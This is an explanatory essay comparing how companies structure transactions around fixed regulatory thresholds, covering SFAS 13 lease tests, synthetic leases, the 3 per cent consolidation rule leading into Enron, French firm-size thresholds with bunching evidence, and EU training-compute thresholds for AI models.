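# Structuring around fixed thresholds: lease accounting and AI regulation

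## Thresholds, structuring and training compute explained

Many laws and accounting standards take effect at a fixed number. For years a French company with 50 employees had to set up a works council, and a company with 49 did not. Lawyers and accountants call such a number a bright line: a fixed, usually numerical test that decides by itself whether a rule applies. A company close to a bright line has a reason to rearrange its affairs so that it lands on the favourable side. Structuring means doing this while keeping most of the substance of the transaction, product or project. (In US banking law the same word names a crime, the splitting of cash deposits to stay under a reporting limit. In accounting, structuring is ordinarily lawful.)

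From 1976, US companies could keep a lease off the balance sheet if it fell below certain percentages, and for four decades many structured leases to fall just below them. Since 2022, governments have also put fixed thresholds into AI rules, such as for a chip's performance or the amount of computation used to train a model.

Two hypothetical airlines leased identical aircraft, each worth $100 million. The first airline's payments had a present value (their worth today, after discounting for interest) of $90 million, and the second's $89.9 million. Under the 1976 standard, the first airline had a capital lease because its payments reached 90 per cent of the aircraft's value, so it had to record both an asset and a debt. If the second airline's contract met none of the standard's other tests for a capital lease, it was an operating lease, treated as a rental, and the airline's balance sheet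 showed neither the aircraft nor a debt.

Suppose two developers train AI models, one using 1.01 × 10^25 arithmetic operations (10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros) and the other 0.99 × 10^25. EU law presumes that the first model poses "systemic risk", so its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The second developer starts with none of these duties, although a 2 per cent difference in training operations would hardly affect what the models can do.

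### Why rule-makers use bright lines

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value on some measure gets more scrutiny. The report also acknowledges a basic weakness: most risks vary continuously, but a threshold divides them into two categories. Rule-makers accept this for practical reasons. A company can work out in advance whether a duty applies to it, and an inspector can check the answer easily, often from a single document. Two companies with the same number also get the same treatment, regardless of their lawyers or the official handling the file.

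The alternative is a standard in the legal sense, a command whose content is decided after the event. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. (Accountants use "standard" for any official pronouncement, including ones full of bright lines.) Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create, because the rule-maker must settle the content beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because each person must guess what the command requires and each court must then decide. The cost of creating a rule is paid once, while the cost of using a standard recurs with every case, so a rule is worth its higher initial cost when the same question comes up often. Kaplow added that people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can find out cheaply what that is.

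On this reasoning, rules suit leases because companies sign huge numbers of them. Rules less obviously suit the largest AI models, since few developers train them and a regulator could conceivably look at each one.

A bright line also has a drawback, because it nearly always rests on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the rule-maker cares about. In AI, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the amount of computation used in training correlates with a model's loss (the error in its predictions), loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. None of these correlations is tight, so a low threshold will catch harmless models and a high one will miss dangerous ones. A more detailed rule could reduce the part of this problem that comes from using only one number. Kaplow treated how detailed a law is as a separate question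 from when it gets its content.

Structuring is another drawback of bright lines, and it results from the certainty that makes them attractive. A firm that knows exactly where the line is also knows how far it must shrink to fall below it. A vague standard gives firms no number to aim for, but they can still act strategically. A firm that understands its compliance costs better than the regulator does can try to influence what the regulator will later consider reasonable.

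### When structuring pays, and how to detect it

A firm gains from structuring when

burden avoided > cost of altering the project + (probability of a penalty × size of the penalty).

The cost of altering the project includes advisers' fees and, more importantly, any value the project loses. The second airline's cost was close to nothing because it only had to trim the payments by 0.1 per cent of the aircraft's value. A threshold is harder to get around when it measures something that a firm cannot change without also changing the substance of the project.

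Economists have studied this trade-off closely in France, where, in the period they examined, a company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, modelled a manager who either stops at 49 workers or grows to some larger size n and bears the duties. Write w for the wage, t for the extra cost per worker as a share of the wage, K for any fixed cost, and profit(n) for what the firm would earn at size n without the duties. The manager stops at 49 when

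t × w × n + K > profit(n) − profit(49).

The left side is the burden avoided, and the right side is the profit given up by staying small. Staying small is legal, so the penalty term is zero.

Nobody can observe these quantities firm by firm, but economists can observe bunching, which is an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold compared with what one would expect without it. The test starts from the distribution of cases well away from the threshold. In most countries firm sizes follow a power law, so a plot of the number of firms against their size, with both on logarithmic scales, is close to a straight line. The economist extends that line through the region around the threshold, then counts the excess firms below the threshold and the missing firms above it.

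In the French tax data for 2000, the excess of firms begins at about 46 workers, and the shortage runs from 50 to about 59. US data show no such bulge below 50. Of French firms with exactly 49 workers, 12 per cent had the same number the next year, against 4 per cent of those with 47. Garicano and colleagues inferred from the shape of the distribution that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They estimated the burden at roughly €13,900 a year for the marginal firm, which would have had about 59 workers had it crossed the threshold. Company accounts suggested that growing from 49 to 59 workers brought in about €13,500, so the two sides of the inequality are nearly equal, as they should be for a firm that is indifferent. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

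That last estimate depends on firms having really stayed small, and there is good reason to doubt that they all did. The tax data contain the headcount that each employer declares. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt the same headcount from social security records, which list workers one by one, and the peak at 49 vanished. The share of employers who declared fewer workers than the records showed rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent around the threshold. Understatement by one worker jumped among firms that really had 50, understatement by two jumped among firms that had 51, and so on, in each case just enough to declare 49.

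Garicano and colleagues had thought cheating by firms was minor, citing heavy fines and the 2,190 inspectors the French state employed in 2009. But according to Askenazy and colleagues, those inspectors looked for undeclared workers and ignored the headcount on the tax return, which generally did not affect the tax due. The expected penalty for a false figure was therefore close to zero. Under-reporting also helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with one jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared headcount reached 50, but did not jump when the real workforce reached 50, even though the law used a measure of the real workforce.

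Some firms surely did hold back from hiring. Garicano and colleagues also found a break at 50 in payroll-based data, though a fainter one, and a spike in investment per worker near the threshold, as one would expect if firms bought machines instead of hiring. The spike is weaker evidence than it looks, because an employer who understates the headcount raises investment per declared worker without buying anything. The 3.4 per cent estimate is probably too high. A bunching test shows that reported numbers cluster below a line, but a second, independent record is needed to tell whether firms changed their conduct or only their paperwork. The test also needs many cases, and there are far fewer large AI models in the world than the 41,000 or so manufacturing firms used for the French estimates.

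### Training compute

The most common fixed threshold in AI law is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens this total to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, which is a rate, to the car's speed. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres in the early 2020s, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, which Heim and Koessler convert to about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed.

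For language models there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that it trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the parameter should then change takes about four more.

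Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold of 10^25. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

A developer chooses both inputs. The smaller model could train on almost 24 trillion tokens before crossing 10^25. The larger one could stay under only by stopping at about 4.1 trillion, roughly a quarter of its data, which would make it a much worse model. This is why Heim and Koessler regard training compute as difficult to circumvent: with a given architecture and training method, less compute means a less capable model, and so less of the risk the rule addresses. In terms of the inequality, the cost of altering the project is high. The airline, by contrast, could make a slightly smaller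 lease payment and still get exactly the same aircraft.

The protection weakens if the developer can also change the method. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier capabilities with training compute below a threshold, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model (train it further on selected data), reuse components of other models, expand a trained model instead of starting afresh, or let the finished model do far more computing each time it answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, while fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the cost. These figures date from 2024, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning after the main run. A competitor above the threshold can use the same techniques,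 so they narrow the gap between the two models less than the multiples suggest.

Whether a project exceeds a threshold can also depend on which compute is counted. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates typically cover the final run of pre-training, the long first phase of training on broad data, and leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU's definition is wider.

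### Structuring, breach and ordinary change

Methods also improve when nobody is trying to avoid a threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, performance that once took 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take 9.5 × 10^24 after eighteen months, so ordinary engineering would bring a model with that performance below the European threshold. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress, as opposed to circumvention. It still weakens the threshold, but nobody is at fault, and the remedy is to update the number.

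Suppose a regulator sees a model with reported training compute of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developer may have planned for 1.1 × 10^25 and cut the training data after a lawyer mentioned the threshold, which is structuring, and lawful. Or the developer may have used 1.1 × 10^25 and left part of the run out of the report, which is a breach. Or it may have wanted a model of this size from the start, because smaller models are cheaper to run. To tell these cases apart, the regulator needs to know what the developer would have done without the threshold. The best evidence is usually something with a known date, such as a training plan from before the rule, or a late change that cost money and served no other purpose.

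A regulator also needs a reliable measurement to rule out a breach, and AI regulators are about as poorly placed to get one as the French tax office was. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all the jurisdictions it compared relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them.

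## The 1976 US lease standard and its 75 and 90 per cent tests

The 90 per cent test that separated the two airlines came out of nearly thirty years of argument over when a lease should count as a purchase. A company that leases a machine for most of its working life gets much the same use from it as a company that buys it with a loan, and owes much the same payments. In 1949 the US accounting profession told companies to describe long leases in the notes to their accounts, and to record an asset and a debt where a lease was clearly a purchase in substance. Companies almost never recorded leases as purchases, according to *History of Lease Accounting* (2007), a staff paper of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB).

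In 1962 John Myers, in a study for the US accountants' institute, proposed putting all leases on the balance sheet, because any lease gives the lessee (the party using the property) a valuable right. The board that then set US standards chose a narrower rule. In 1964 it told lessees to record only leases that were in effect purchases, where the lessee was building up a stake in the property, for instance by paying more than a fair rent at first and then having an option to buy cheaply. Lessees did not have to record a lease at an ordinary rent, even if it lasted for the asset's whole life. Lessors (the owners) followed a different test, based on who carried the risks of ownership, so the same contract could be a sale in the lessor's books and a rental in the lessee's.

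Percentage tests for leases first appeared in the 1970s. In 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, required them to disclose the present value of any lease that covered at least 75 per cent of the asset's life or assured the lessor of recovering the asset's full value. The new Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body that sets US accounting standards, used the 75 per cent figure in a 1975 draft. It added a second test, under which a lease counted as a purchase if the asset would be worth less than 25 per cent of its starting value when the lease ended. This test ignored the time value of money, since it treated a resale three years away the same as one thirty years away. In 1976 FASB replaced it with a test that compared the present value of the lessee's payments with the value of the asset, and set the threshold at 90 per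 cent. FASB issued the final standard that November as Statement of Financial Accounting Standards No. 13 (SFAS 13).

### The principle and the four tests

The principle behind FASB's *Accounting for Leases* (1976), to give SFAS 13 its title, is that a lessee should account for a lease as a purchase financed by debt if it transfers substantially all the benefits and risks of ownership. FASB put this sentence in an appendix. The operative paragraph has four tests, and a lease that met any one of them was a capital lease:

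1. Ownership passes to the lessee by the end of the lease.
2. The lessee has an option to buy at a price so low that it seems reasonably certain to do so.
3. The lease runs for 75 per cent or more of the asset's estimated economic life.
4. The present value of the minimum lease payments is 90 per cent or more of the asset's fair value (less any investment tax credit that the lessor keeps).

Every other lease was an operating lease. Minimum lease payments are the sums the lessee must pay or could be required to pay, excluding running costs such as insurance and maintenance. The two percentage tests did not apply to a lease that began in the last 25 per cent of the asset's life.

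FASB justified accepting 75 per cent of an asset's life, instead of all of it, on the grounds that equipment works best when it is new, so a lessee who has it for the first three-quarters of its life gets well over three-quarters of the benefit. This reasoning supports a threshold below 100 per cent, but it would support 70 or 80 per cent equally well. Some board members thought, like Myers, that every lease creates an asset and a debt. They still voted for SFAS 13 because they considered it an improvement on the existing rules and a step towards treating all leases that way.

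### A worked lease

Suppose a machine is worth $1,000,000 and should last ten years. A manufacturer that can borrow at 8 per cent leases it for seven years and pays at the end of each year. The contract does not transfer ownership or offer a cheap purchase, and seven years is only 70 per cent of the machine's life, so the 90 per cent test decides the matter. For equal yearly payments,

present value = payment × (1 − 1.08^−7) / 0.08 = payment × 5.20637.

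Dividing $900,000 by 5.20637 gives a yearly rent of about $172,865. At that rent, rounded up to $172,866 so that the present value reaches $900,000, the manufacturer has a capital lease and must record the machine as an asset and $900,000 as a debt. If the rent is $193 lower, at $172,673, the present value falls to $899,000, or 89.9 per cent. The lease is then an operating lease, and the manufacturer keeps a debt of roughly $899,000 off its balance sheet.

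If the manufacturer has $1,000,000 of other debt and $1,000,000 of equity, the capital lease would have raised its ratio of debt to equity from 1.0 to 1.9. It would also have reduced early profits. In the first year, a capital lease costs $72,000 in interest and, if the manufacturer spreads the $900,000 evenly over seven years, $128,571 in depreciation. The total is about $28,000 more than the rent on the operating lease. The difference reverses in later years, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit still has a reason to prefer the operating lease.

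Altering the project costs the lessor $1,000 in present value. To earn the same 8 per cent, it has to sell the machine after seven years for about $173,100 instead of $171,400. The lessee could easily cover that cost with a fee or a small concession elsewhere.

### Other ways below the line

Cutting the rent was the most obvious method, but the other inputs to the percentage tests were also estimates or contract terms. *Is Lessee Accounting Working?* (Dieter, 1979) examined them one by one when the standard was less than three years old. Dieter worked at Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest accounting firms, and saw what clients were asking for.

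Companies could easily stay below the 75 per cent threshold, because an asset's life is an estimate. If the manufacturer can argue that the machine will last 12 years instead of ten, the lease can run for almost nine. Dieter reported that companies with eight-year equipment leases commonly estimated the equipment's life at 12 to 15 years. Some large retailers gave their buildings lives of 50 to 75 years, reasoning that an old shop can become a warehouse. A 50-year lease covers only two-thirds of a 75-year life. But SFAS 13 defined economic life by the use intended when the lease began, and Dieter doubted that the years as a warehouse should count.

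Renewal options helped lessees keep a lease below both percentage thresholds. Option years counted toward the lease term mainly when the renewal rent was a bargain, or when a penalty for leaving made renewal reasonably certain. A manufacturer that expected to need the machine for nine years could therefore sign for seven, with an option to renew at the market rent. Both sides then bear some real risk, since the market rent may rise and the lessor may get the machine back after seven years.

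The discount rate gave lessees another way to stay below 90 per cent. A lessee used its own borrowing rate unless it could practicably learn the rate built into the lessor's pricing and that rate was lower. The lessor's rate usually was lower, and using it would have raised the present value of the rent, so lessees had good reason not to learn it. They asked the lessor for the rate, were refused, and told their auditors so. At 9 per cent instead of 8, the present value of the original $172,866 rent is only 87 per cent of the machine's value, so the lease counts as an operating lease with no change to the contract. FASB proposed that lessees should estimate the lessor's rate, but then put off the decision because the estimate depends on the asset's value at the end of the lease, and the board had not settled how to allow for inflation.

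The minimum payments excluded contingent rent, which is rent that depends on future events. Shops, for example, often pay a base rent plus a percentage of sales. According to Dieter, drafters soon learned to lower the base slightly and raise the percentage slightly, which brought the calculation to 89 per cent and exposed the lessor to hardly any more risk. In a bolder version, the whole rent was a multiple of the prime interest rate, capped at the amount due when the prime rate was 4 per cent. Interest rates were near 10 per cent, so the rent was effectively fixed, but on the prevailing reading all of it was contingent and none counted towards the minimum payments. In December 1978 FASB proposed counting such rents at the interest rate in force when the lease began.

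The last term companies could adjust was the residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if the asset is worth less than a stated amount when the lease ends. In the worked lease, the lessor still needs about $171,400 from the resale. If the manufacturer, as lessee, guarantees that price, its minimum payments rise by $100,000 in present value, from 89.9 to 99.9 per cent. If an insurer gives the guarantee instead, the lessor counts it but the lessee does not, because under SFAS 13 third-party guarantees entered only the lessor's calculation. The lessor can then record a sale or a loan while the lessee records a rental, which is the mismatch that FASB had hoped to remove. By 1979, Dieter wrote, agreements with this split result were common.

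Lessees could also cap their own guarantees. Dieter's example is a new Volvo worth $10,000, which a driver leases for a year at $300 a month. If the driver guaranteed the full $8,000 that the lessor expected the car to fetch, the payments would far exceed 90 per cent of the car's value. If the driver covers only a fall from $8,000 to $3,000, the guarantee counts as $5,000. Adding $3,600 of rent gives $8,600 even before discounting, which is below the $9,000 threshold, so the lease is an operating lease. The lessor bears only the risk that a one-year-old Volvo will be worth less than $3,000. A FASB interpretation confirmed that only the capped amount counted.

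Some lessees escaped the 90 per cent test. Only the 75 per cent test applied if the value of part of a building could not be determined objectively, and shops in malls uniformly maintained that the value of their space could not be. Airlines had an outright exemption for airport terminals owned by public authorities. One large retailer had reported more than 160 financing leases, worth about $50 million, under the SEC's 1973 disclosure rule, but reported 50 capital leases, worth $25 million, under SFAS 13. Much of that drop occurred without new contracts, since Dieter traced it mainly to the treatment of option periods, shopping malls and public property.

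FASB answered these problems one at a time. By May 1979 it had amended the standard four times and issued six interpretations, and three more amendments were in draft. Dieter thought the fault lay in the objective. FASB had compromised between recording all leases and recording only those where title passes, and any line between the two is arbitrary. In March 1979 a majority of the board said tentatively that they would support putting all leases on the balance sheet if they reopened the standard. In 2016 FASB adopted a standard that did this for all but short leases.

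### What companies did after 1976

Dieter's evidence comes from long experience as a practitioner. *Economic Consequences of Accounting Standards* (Imhoff and Thomas, 1988) provides measurements. Because of a 1973 SEC rule, companies had already been disclosing in footnotes how much debt their capital leases would have represented. An outsider could therefore predict what each balance sheet should look like once SFAS 13 moved those leases onto it. For the companies that leased most, recorded debt should have roughly doubled.

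Lessees also had about two years to rewrite their contracts. They had complained that the new debts would put them in breach of their loan agreements, which often limit a borrower's debt, so FASB at first gave them until 1981 to bring old leases onto the balance sheet. The SEC moved the deadline up to 1978.

Imhoff and Thomas measured how each company's capital leases changed over three two-year periods: before the transition (1974 to 1976), during it (1976 to 1978) and after it (1978 to 1980). This gave 1,987 observations, each covering one company in one period. They fitted the equation

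change in capital leases = a + b × starting level + D × (c + d × footnoted leases),

where D is 1 for the transition and 0 for the other periods. The term b allows for the ordinary tendency of heavy lessees to drift back towards the average. If companies had simply moved their footnoted leases onto the balance sheet, d would be zero, because the total would not have changed. The estimate was −0.55. Roughly speaking, a company that had $10 million more in footnoted leases than another company ended up reporting only about $4.5 million more. The term c was slightly positive, so companies with no footnoted leases reported more capital leases than before, equal to about 2 per cent of their other assets. The new definition was wider than the old one and did catch some leases that had previously escaped.

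Airlines and retailers leased far more than other companies, so anything that hit those industries in the late 1970s could have produced the same pattern. To control for this, Imhoff and Thomas formed 79 pairs, each with one heavy lessee and one light lessee from the same industry, with roughly similar size and total borrowing. Across these pairs, the marginal fall was 46 per cent. The median heavy lessee's capital leases fell during the transition by 6.8 per cent of its non-lease assets, and the median light lessee's by 0.9 per cent. For the heavy lessees, this was a 45 per cent drop from their starting level.

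Companies replaced most of the lost capital leases with operating leases. In the paired sample, operating lease commitments rose by about 37 cents for each extra dollar of footnoted leases. They rose sharply during the transition but were flat before and after. For the median company, the increase in operating lease payments offset 69 per cent of the fall in capital lease payments. Heavy lessees also cut their total leasing slightly and kept cutting it after 1978, which suggests a slow move to other kinds of finance.

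The evidence of a move from debt to equity is weaker. The main regressions showed no such move, so the two researchers counted unusually large changes. During the transition, 21 heavy lessees had large increases in equity and 11 had large decreases. For ordinary debt, 24 had large reductions and 15 had large increases. The overall comparison between the pairs was marginally significant for debt and not significant for equity.

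The timing, the pairing and the link between a company's exposure and its response make a strong case that SFAS 13 caused the shift to operating leases. But companies chose how much to lease, and two otherwise similar companies may have leased different amounts for a reason that also affected what they did next. The IASB's *Academic Research on Lease Accounting* (2007) cites a study by Godfrey and Warren that gives some reassurance, because it found similar changes in Australia after that country adopted its own lease standard.

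The larger gap is that Imhoff and Thomas worked with company totals and did not see the terms of individual leases. One company may have reduced the present value of a lease's payments from 92 to 89.9 per cent of the asset's fair value and changed nothing else. Another may have replaced a ten-year lease with a four-year one and returned real risk to the lessor. Only the first was structuring, but both appear in the data as a fall in capital leases and a rise in operating leases.

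### The SEC's count in 2005

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding much of its debt in special-purpose entities (companies or trusts created for one transaction). Congress then ordered the SEC to study what US companies were keeping off their balance sheets. In June 2005 SEC staff reported on the filings of 200 companies, the 100 largest by market value and 100 others drawn at random. Of these, 77 per cent reported operating leases and about 31 per cent capital leases. The companies had committed to future payments of $206 billion under operating leases and $16 billion under capital leases.

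The staff estimated that the roughly 10,100 active US listed companies had $1.25 trillion in operating lease commitments, more than 25 times the figure for capital leases. The estimate is rough because the staff extrapolated more than $1 trillion of it from 100 randomly chosen companies, which owed $10.5 billion between them and stood in for about 10,000 others. The staff also did not discount the payments to present value. For example, ten equal yearly payments discounted at 8 per cent are worth about 67 per cent of their face total, so the debt missing from balance sheets would have been well below $1.25 trillion.

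Large totals do not prove structuring either, because a chain that rents its shops for five years at a time has the kind of operating leases that FASB meant to leave off the balance sheet. SEC staff still thought structuring was widespread. They wrote that leases clustered at terms that "approach, but do not cross" the bright lines, and that over 30 years lease structuring had become an industry, with lawyers, lenders, investment banks, accountants and insurers selling advice. They added that critics would think much better of SFAS 13 if companies still wrote the kind of leases that existed when FASB drafted it.

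A year earlier, Weil (2004), in *How Leases Play A Shadowy Role In Accounting*, described in the *Wall Street Journal* how the advice was sold. The finance arm of the computer maker Sun Microsystems advertised leasing as a way "to keep the asset off your balance sheet", and a car-leasing firm in Louisiana promised accounts that would look better to a banker. Weil added up the operating lease commitments in the footnotes of companies in the S&P 500 share index and found $482 billion, equal to 8 per cent of their reported debt. The proportion was far higher at some companies. US Airways, which had just gone bankrupt for the second time, had shown $3.15 billion of long-term debt on its last audited balance sheet and a further $7.39 billion of aircraft leases in the notes.

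### Is there a pile at 89 per cent?

No study appears to have run a bunching test like the French one on leases. The test would need the present value of the payments as a share of the asset's value for thousands of leases. Outsiders cannot calculate this ratio from the footnotes to company accounts, which give total payments for future years but omit each asset's value, the discount rate and the date each lease began. The SEC staff asserted that leases clustered, drawing partly on their experience of reviewing company accounts, but they published no distribution.

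Even if researchers had the lessees' own calculations, they would have to interpret them as carefully as the French headcounts. A ratio of 89.9 per cent may come from a reduced rent or from a discount rate chosen to keep the ratio below 90 per cent.

The remaining evidence is a few documented cases and the accounts of people who structured leases. The clearest case in Weil is the 19-storey, $260 million headquarters that the railway company Union Pacific opened in Omaha in 2004. Under its first lease the company guaranteed 89.9 per cent of the construction costs, and under a second lease, signed after completion, it guaranteed 85 per cent. Union Pacific ran the building and took an owner's tax deductions, but neither lease appeared on its balance sheet. It is hard to think of a commercial reason for choosing 89.9 per cent. Together with Dieter's account of rents trimmed to 89 per cent, this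 is good evidence that some companies designed leases to fall just below the 90 per cent threshold, but it doesn't show how many did.

### The case for operating leases

Companies had reasons to lease that were unrelated to the balance sheet. The finance chief of the drugstore chain CVS told Weil that the company leased its stores to avoid exposure to volatile property markets. An airline that may need fewer aircraft in five years can return leased ones. A lessor with large taxable profits can use an owner's tax deductions better than a struggling lessee can, and can pass on part of the saving as lower rent. Caskey and Ozel (2021) studied data on companies and individual assets, along with a change in bankruptcy law that affected some leases. They found that volatile operations, tax deductions and the ability to raise more finance were important drivers of leasing.

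Defenders of SFAS 13 also argued that disclosing leases in the footnotes did not hide them. In CFO magazine's report on the SEC study, the president of the Equipment Leasing Association said that no investors were complaining of having been misled. Many professionals clearly knew about the leases. By 2002 the rating agency Standard & Poor's was adding operating leases to debt in its analyses. Li, Sun and Tseng (2023) examined 7,058 debt contracts and found that 71 per cent mentioned off-balance-sheet leases. Shareholders seem to have noticed the leases too. The IASB review describes a study of 29 airlines and 51 grocers in which operating leases were associated with riskier shares about as strongly as ordinary debt was.

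Some readers evidently did not see through the accounting, though, and companies would have had little reason to pay for advice on it if everyone had. In a 1989 experiment, also in the IASB review, Hartman and Sami sent American bankers versions of a loan application that differed only in how the applicant leased. The 90 who gave usable answers set lower interest rates and better credit ratings for an applicant with operating leases than for one with capital leases. The IASB's staff thought this inconclusive, since an operating lease can carry less risk for the lessee. In a 1995 British study, none of 63 stockbrokers' analysts adjusted their figures for operating leases, perhaps because their job was to forecast reported earnings.

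Readers who did adjust for the leases had to guess at the amounts. Two analysts at Morgan Stanley, working from $4.1 billion of lease commitments in the notes of the grocery chain Winn-Dixie, estimated that the leases would add $2.8 billion to its debt and only $1.7 billion to its assets. Winn-Dixie could have calculated both figures from its own contracts. A company can also benefit from structuring when its lender knows all about the leases. If the loan agreement limits debt as reported on the balance sheet, operating leases don't count toward the limit.

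Structuring sometimes cost lessees more than the worked lease suggests. A contract that avoids the second test cannot offer a cheap purchase at the end, so a company that still needs the equipment may have to buy it at market value or extend the lease. Dan Sholem, a leasing adviser, told CFO that some companies ended up paying more than if they had bought the equipment at the outset.

Airlines' later choices give a partial measure of how much leasing had depended on the accounting. In *Leasing Loses Altitude While Ownership Takes Off*, Li and Venkatachalam (2024) found that after FASB adopted its 2016 standard, listed airlines cut their use of operating leases by seven to ten percentage points relative to private airlines and owned more of their aircraft instead.

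## Synthetic leases and the 3 per cent outside-equity rule

A company that wanted the benefits of owning a building without showing the debt had to get past two thresholds. The 90 per cent test decided whether its lease counted as a purchase. Another set of rules, with a threshold of 3 per cent outside equity, decided whether the landlord's assets and debts belonged in the company's accounts. US companies got past both with synthetic leases, using them for headquarters and factories in the 1990s and later for power stations.

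A synthetic lease is treated as a rental in the user's accounts and as a loan on its tax return. Fileti and Steen (2000), in *Synthetic Lease Financing for the Acquisition and Construction of Power Generation Facilities*, explain the difference from a practising lawyer's perspective. Under US tax law, the owner is whoever has the economic benefits and burdens of ownership, which in a synthetic lease is the user. Under SFAS 13, the user could account for the contract as a rental if it met none of four listed tests, so lawyers drafted it that way.

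### A $100 million building

Suppose a software company wants a new headquarters that will cost $100 million. Its bank sets up a trust, a special-purpose entity with no other business. An outside investor puts in $3 million of equity. Lenders put in the other $97 million, as $85 million of senior debt and $12 million of junior debt that ranks behind it. The trust builds the headquarters and leases it to the company for five years. The company pays $7 million a year in rent, which is 7 per cent interest on the $100 million, and covers taxes, insurance and repairs.

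After five years the company can try to renew the lease, buy the building for $100 million, or sell it to someone else on the trust's behalf. If a sale brings in more than $100 million, the company keeps the excess. If it brings in less, the company must cover the shortfall, up to $85 million.

| Value of the building after five years | Company | Equity investor | Junior lenders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
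| $120 million | gains $20 million | no loss | no loss |
| $80 million | loses $20 million | no loss | no loss |
| $15 million | loses $85 million | no loss | no loss |
| $5 million | loses $85 million | loses $3 million | lose $7 million |

The outsiders lose nothing on the building until it has lost 85 per cent of its value. The $85 million comes from the 90 per cent test, which counted both the rent and the guarantee. At 7 per cent, five years of rent plus a full repayment of $100 million would have a present value of exactly $100 million. The company's commitment falls short of that only by the part it does not guarantee:

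present value (in $ million) = 100 − (100 − guarantee) × 1.07^−5.

With a guarantee of $85 million, the result is $89.3 million, so the company has an operating lease. A guarantee of $86 million would raise the result to just over $90 million and make it a capital lease. A longer term also raises the figure, to $92.4 million over ten years with the same $85 million guarantee. This helps explain why synthetic leases generally ran for only five to seven years, the range given in Miller's 2002 article for Californian property lawyers, *Off-Balance-Sheet Sale-Leasebacks and Synthetic Leases After Enron*.

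The company deducts depreciation and interest on its tax return, as an owner would, but reports only rent in its published accounts. The arrangement requires it to pay substantial legal, accounting and advisory fees and to refinance a long-lived building every few years.

A company could not do this with a building it already owned. Under a 1988 FASB standard, a company that sold its property and leased it back had to keep the property on its balance sheet if it retained any "continuing involvement". An option to buy the property back or a guarantee of its value counted as continuing involvement. A synthetic lease included both, so the trust had to build the property or buy it from someone else.

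### The landlord's 3 per cent

The company also had to avoid consolidating the trust, meaning combining the trust's accounts with its own. Consolidation would have put the building and the $97 million of loans on the company's balance sheet even if the lease passed the 90 per cent test.

Companies normally consolidate the businesses in which they hold most of the votes. Votes matter little in a special-purpose entity, because its founding documents usually settle in advance what it will do. In 1990 FASB's Emerging Issues Task Force, a committee that deals with urgent accounting questions, therefore told lessees to consolidate a special-purpose landlord when three conditions all held:

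1. Substantially all of the landlord's activities involve assets leased to that one lessee.
2. The lessee bears the expected risks of the asset's final value, gets substantially all the rewards, and stands behind the landlord's debt.
3. The landlord's legal owner has not made a substantive equity investment that remains at risk for the whole lease.

A typical synthetic lease always met the first two conditions, as Miller points out, so the outcome depended on the third. The SEC said 3 per cent was the smallest investment it would accept as substantive, but deal-makers treated this minimum as sufficient.

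Fileti and Steen's figures show how closely recent power-station deals kept to the 3 per cent rule. KeySpan, a New York energy company, financed a plant in Queens with $412.25 million of senior funding and $12.75 million of equity, which is exactly 3 per cent of the total. PG&E National Energy Group financed one plant in Connecticut and another in California. Ownership certificates made up 3.0 per cent of the funding for each, excluding working capital, reserves and letters of credit. Three deals are a tiny sample, but it is hard to see why investors in three different power stations would have settled on the same share without the rule.

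Companies could use the two thresholds together because each rule covered only part of the deal. The lease standard was based on what the company had promised to pay, however little the landlord's owner had invested. Under the consolidation rule, the company's promises no longer mattered once the owner had put in 3 per cent. A company could therefore take all of the gains and the first 85 per cent of the losses on a building that belonged to someone else under both sets of rules.

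### Enron and the missing equity

Enron had a synthetic lease for $500 million of turbines, but it also used the 3 per cent rule well beyond leasing. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), which examined Enron's partnerships for its board, describes two conditions for leaving a special-purpose entity out of a company's accounts. An independent owner had to invest an amount equal to at least 3 per cent of the entity's assets and keep that money at risk throughout, and that owner had to control the entity.

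In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out its partner in JEDI, a $500 million investment partnership it controlled jointly with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Without a new partner, Enron would have had to consolidate JEDI, so it helped one of its employees, Michael Kopper, form an entity called Chewco to buy the pension fund's share.

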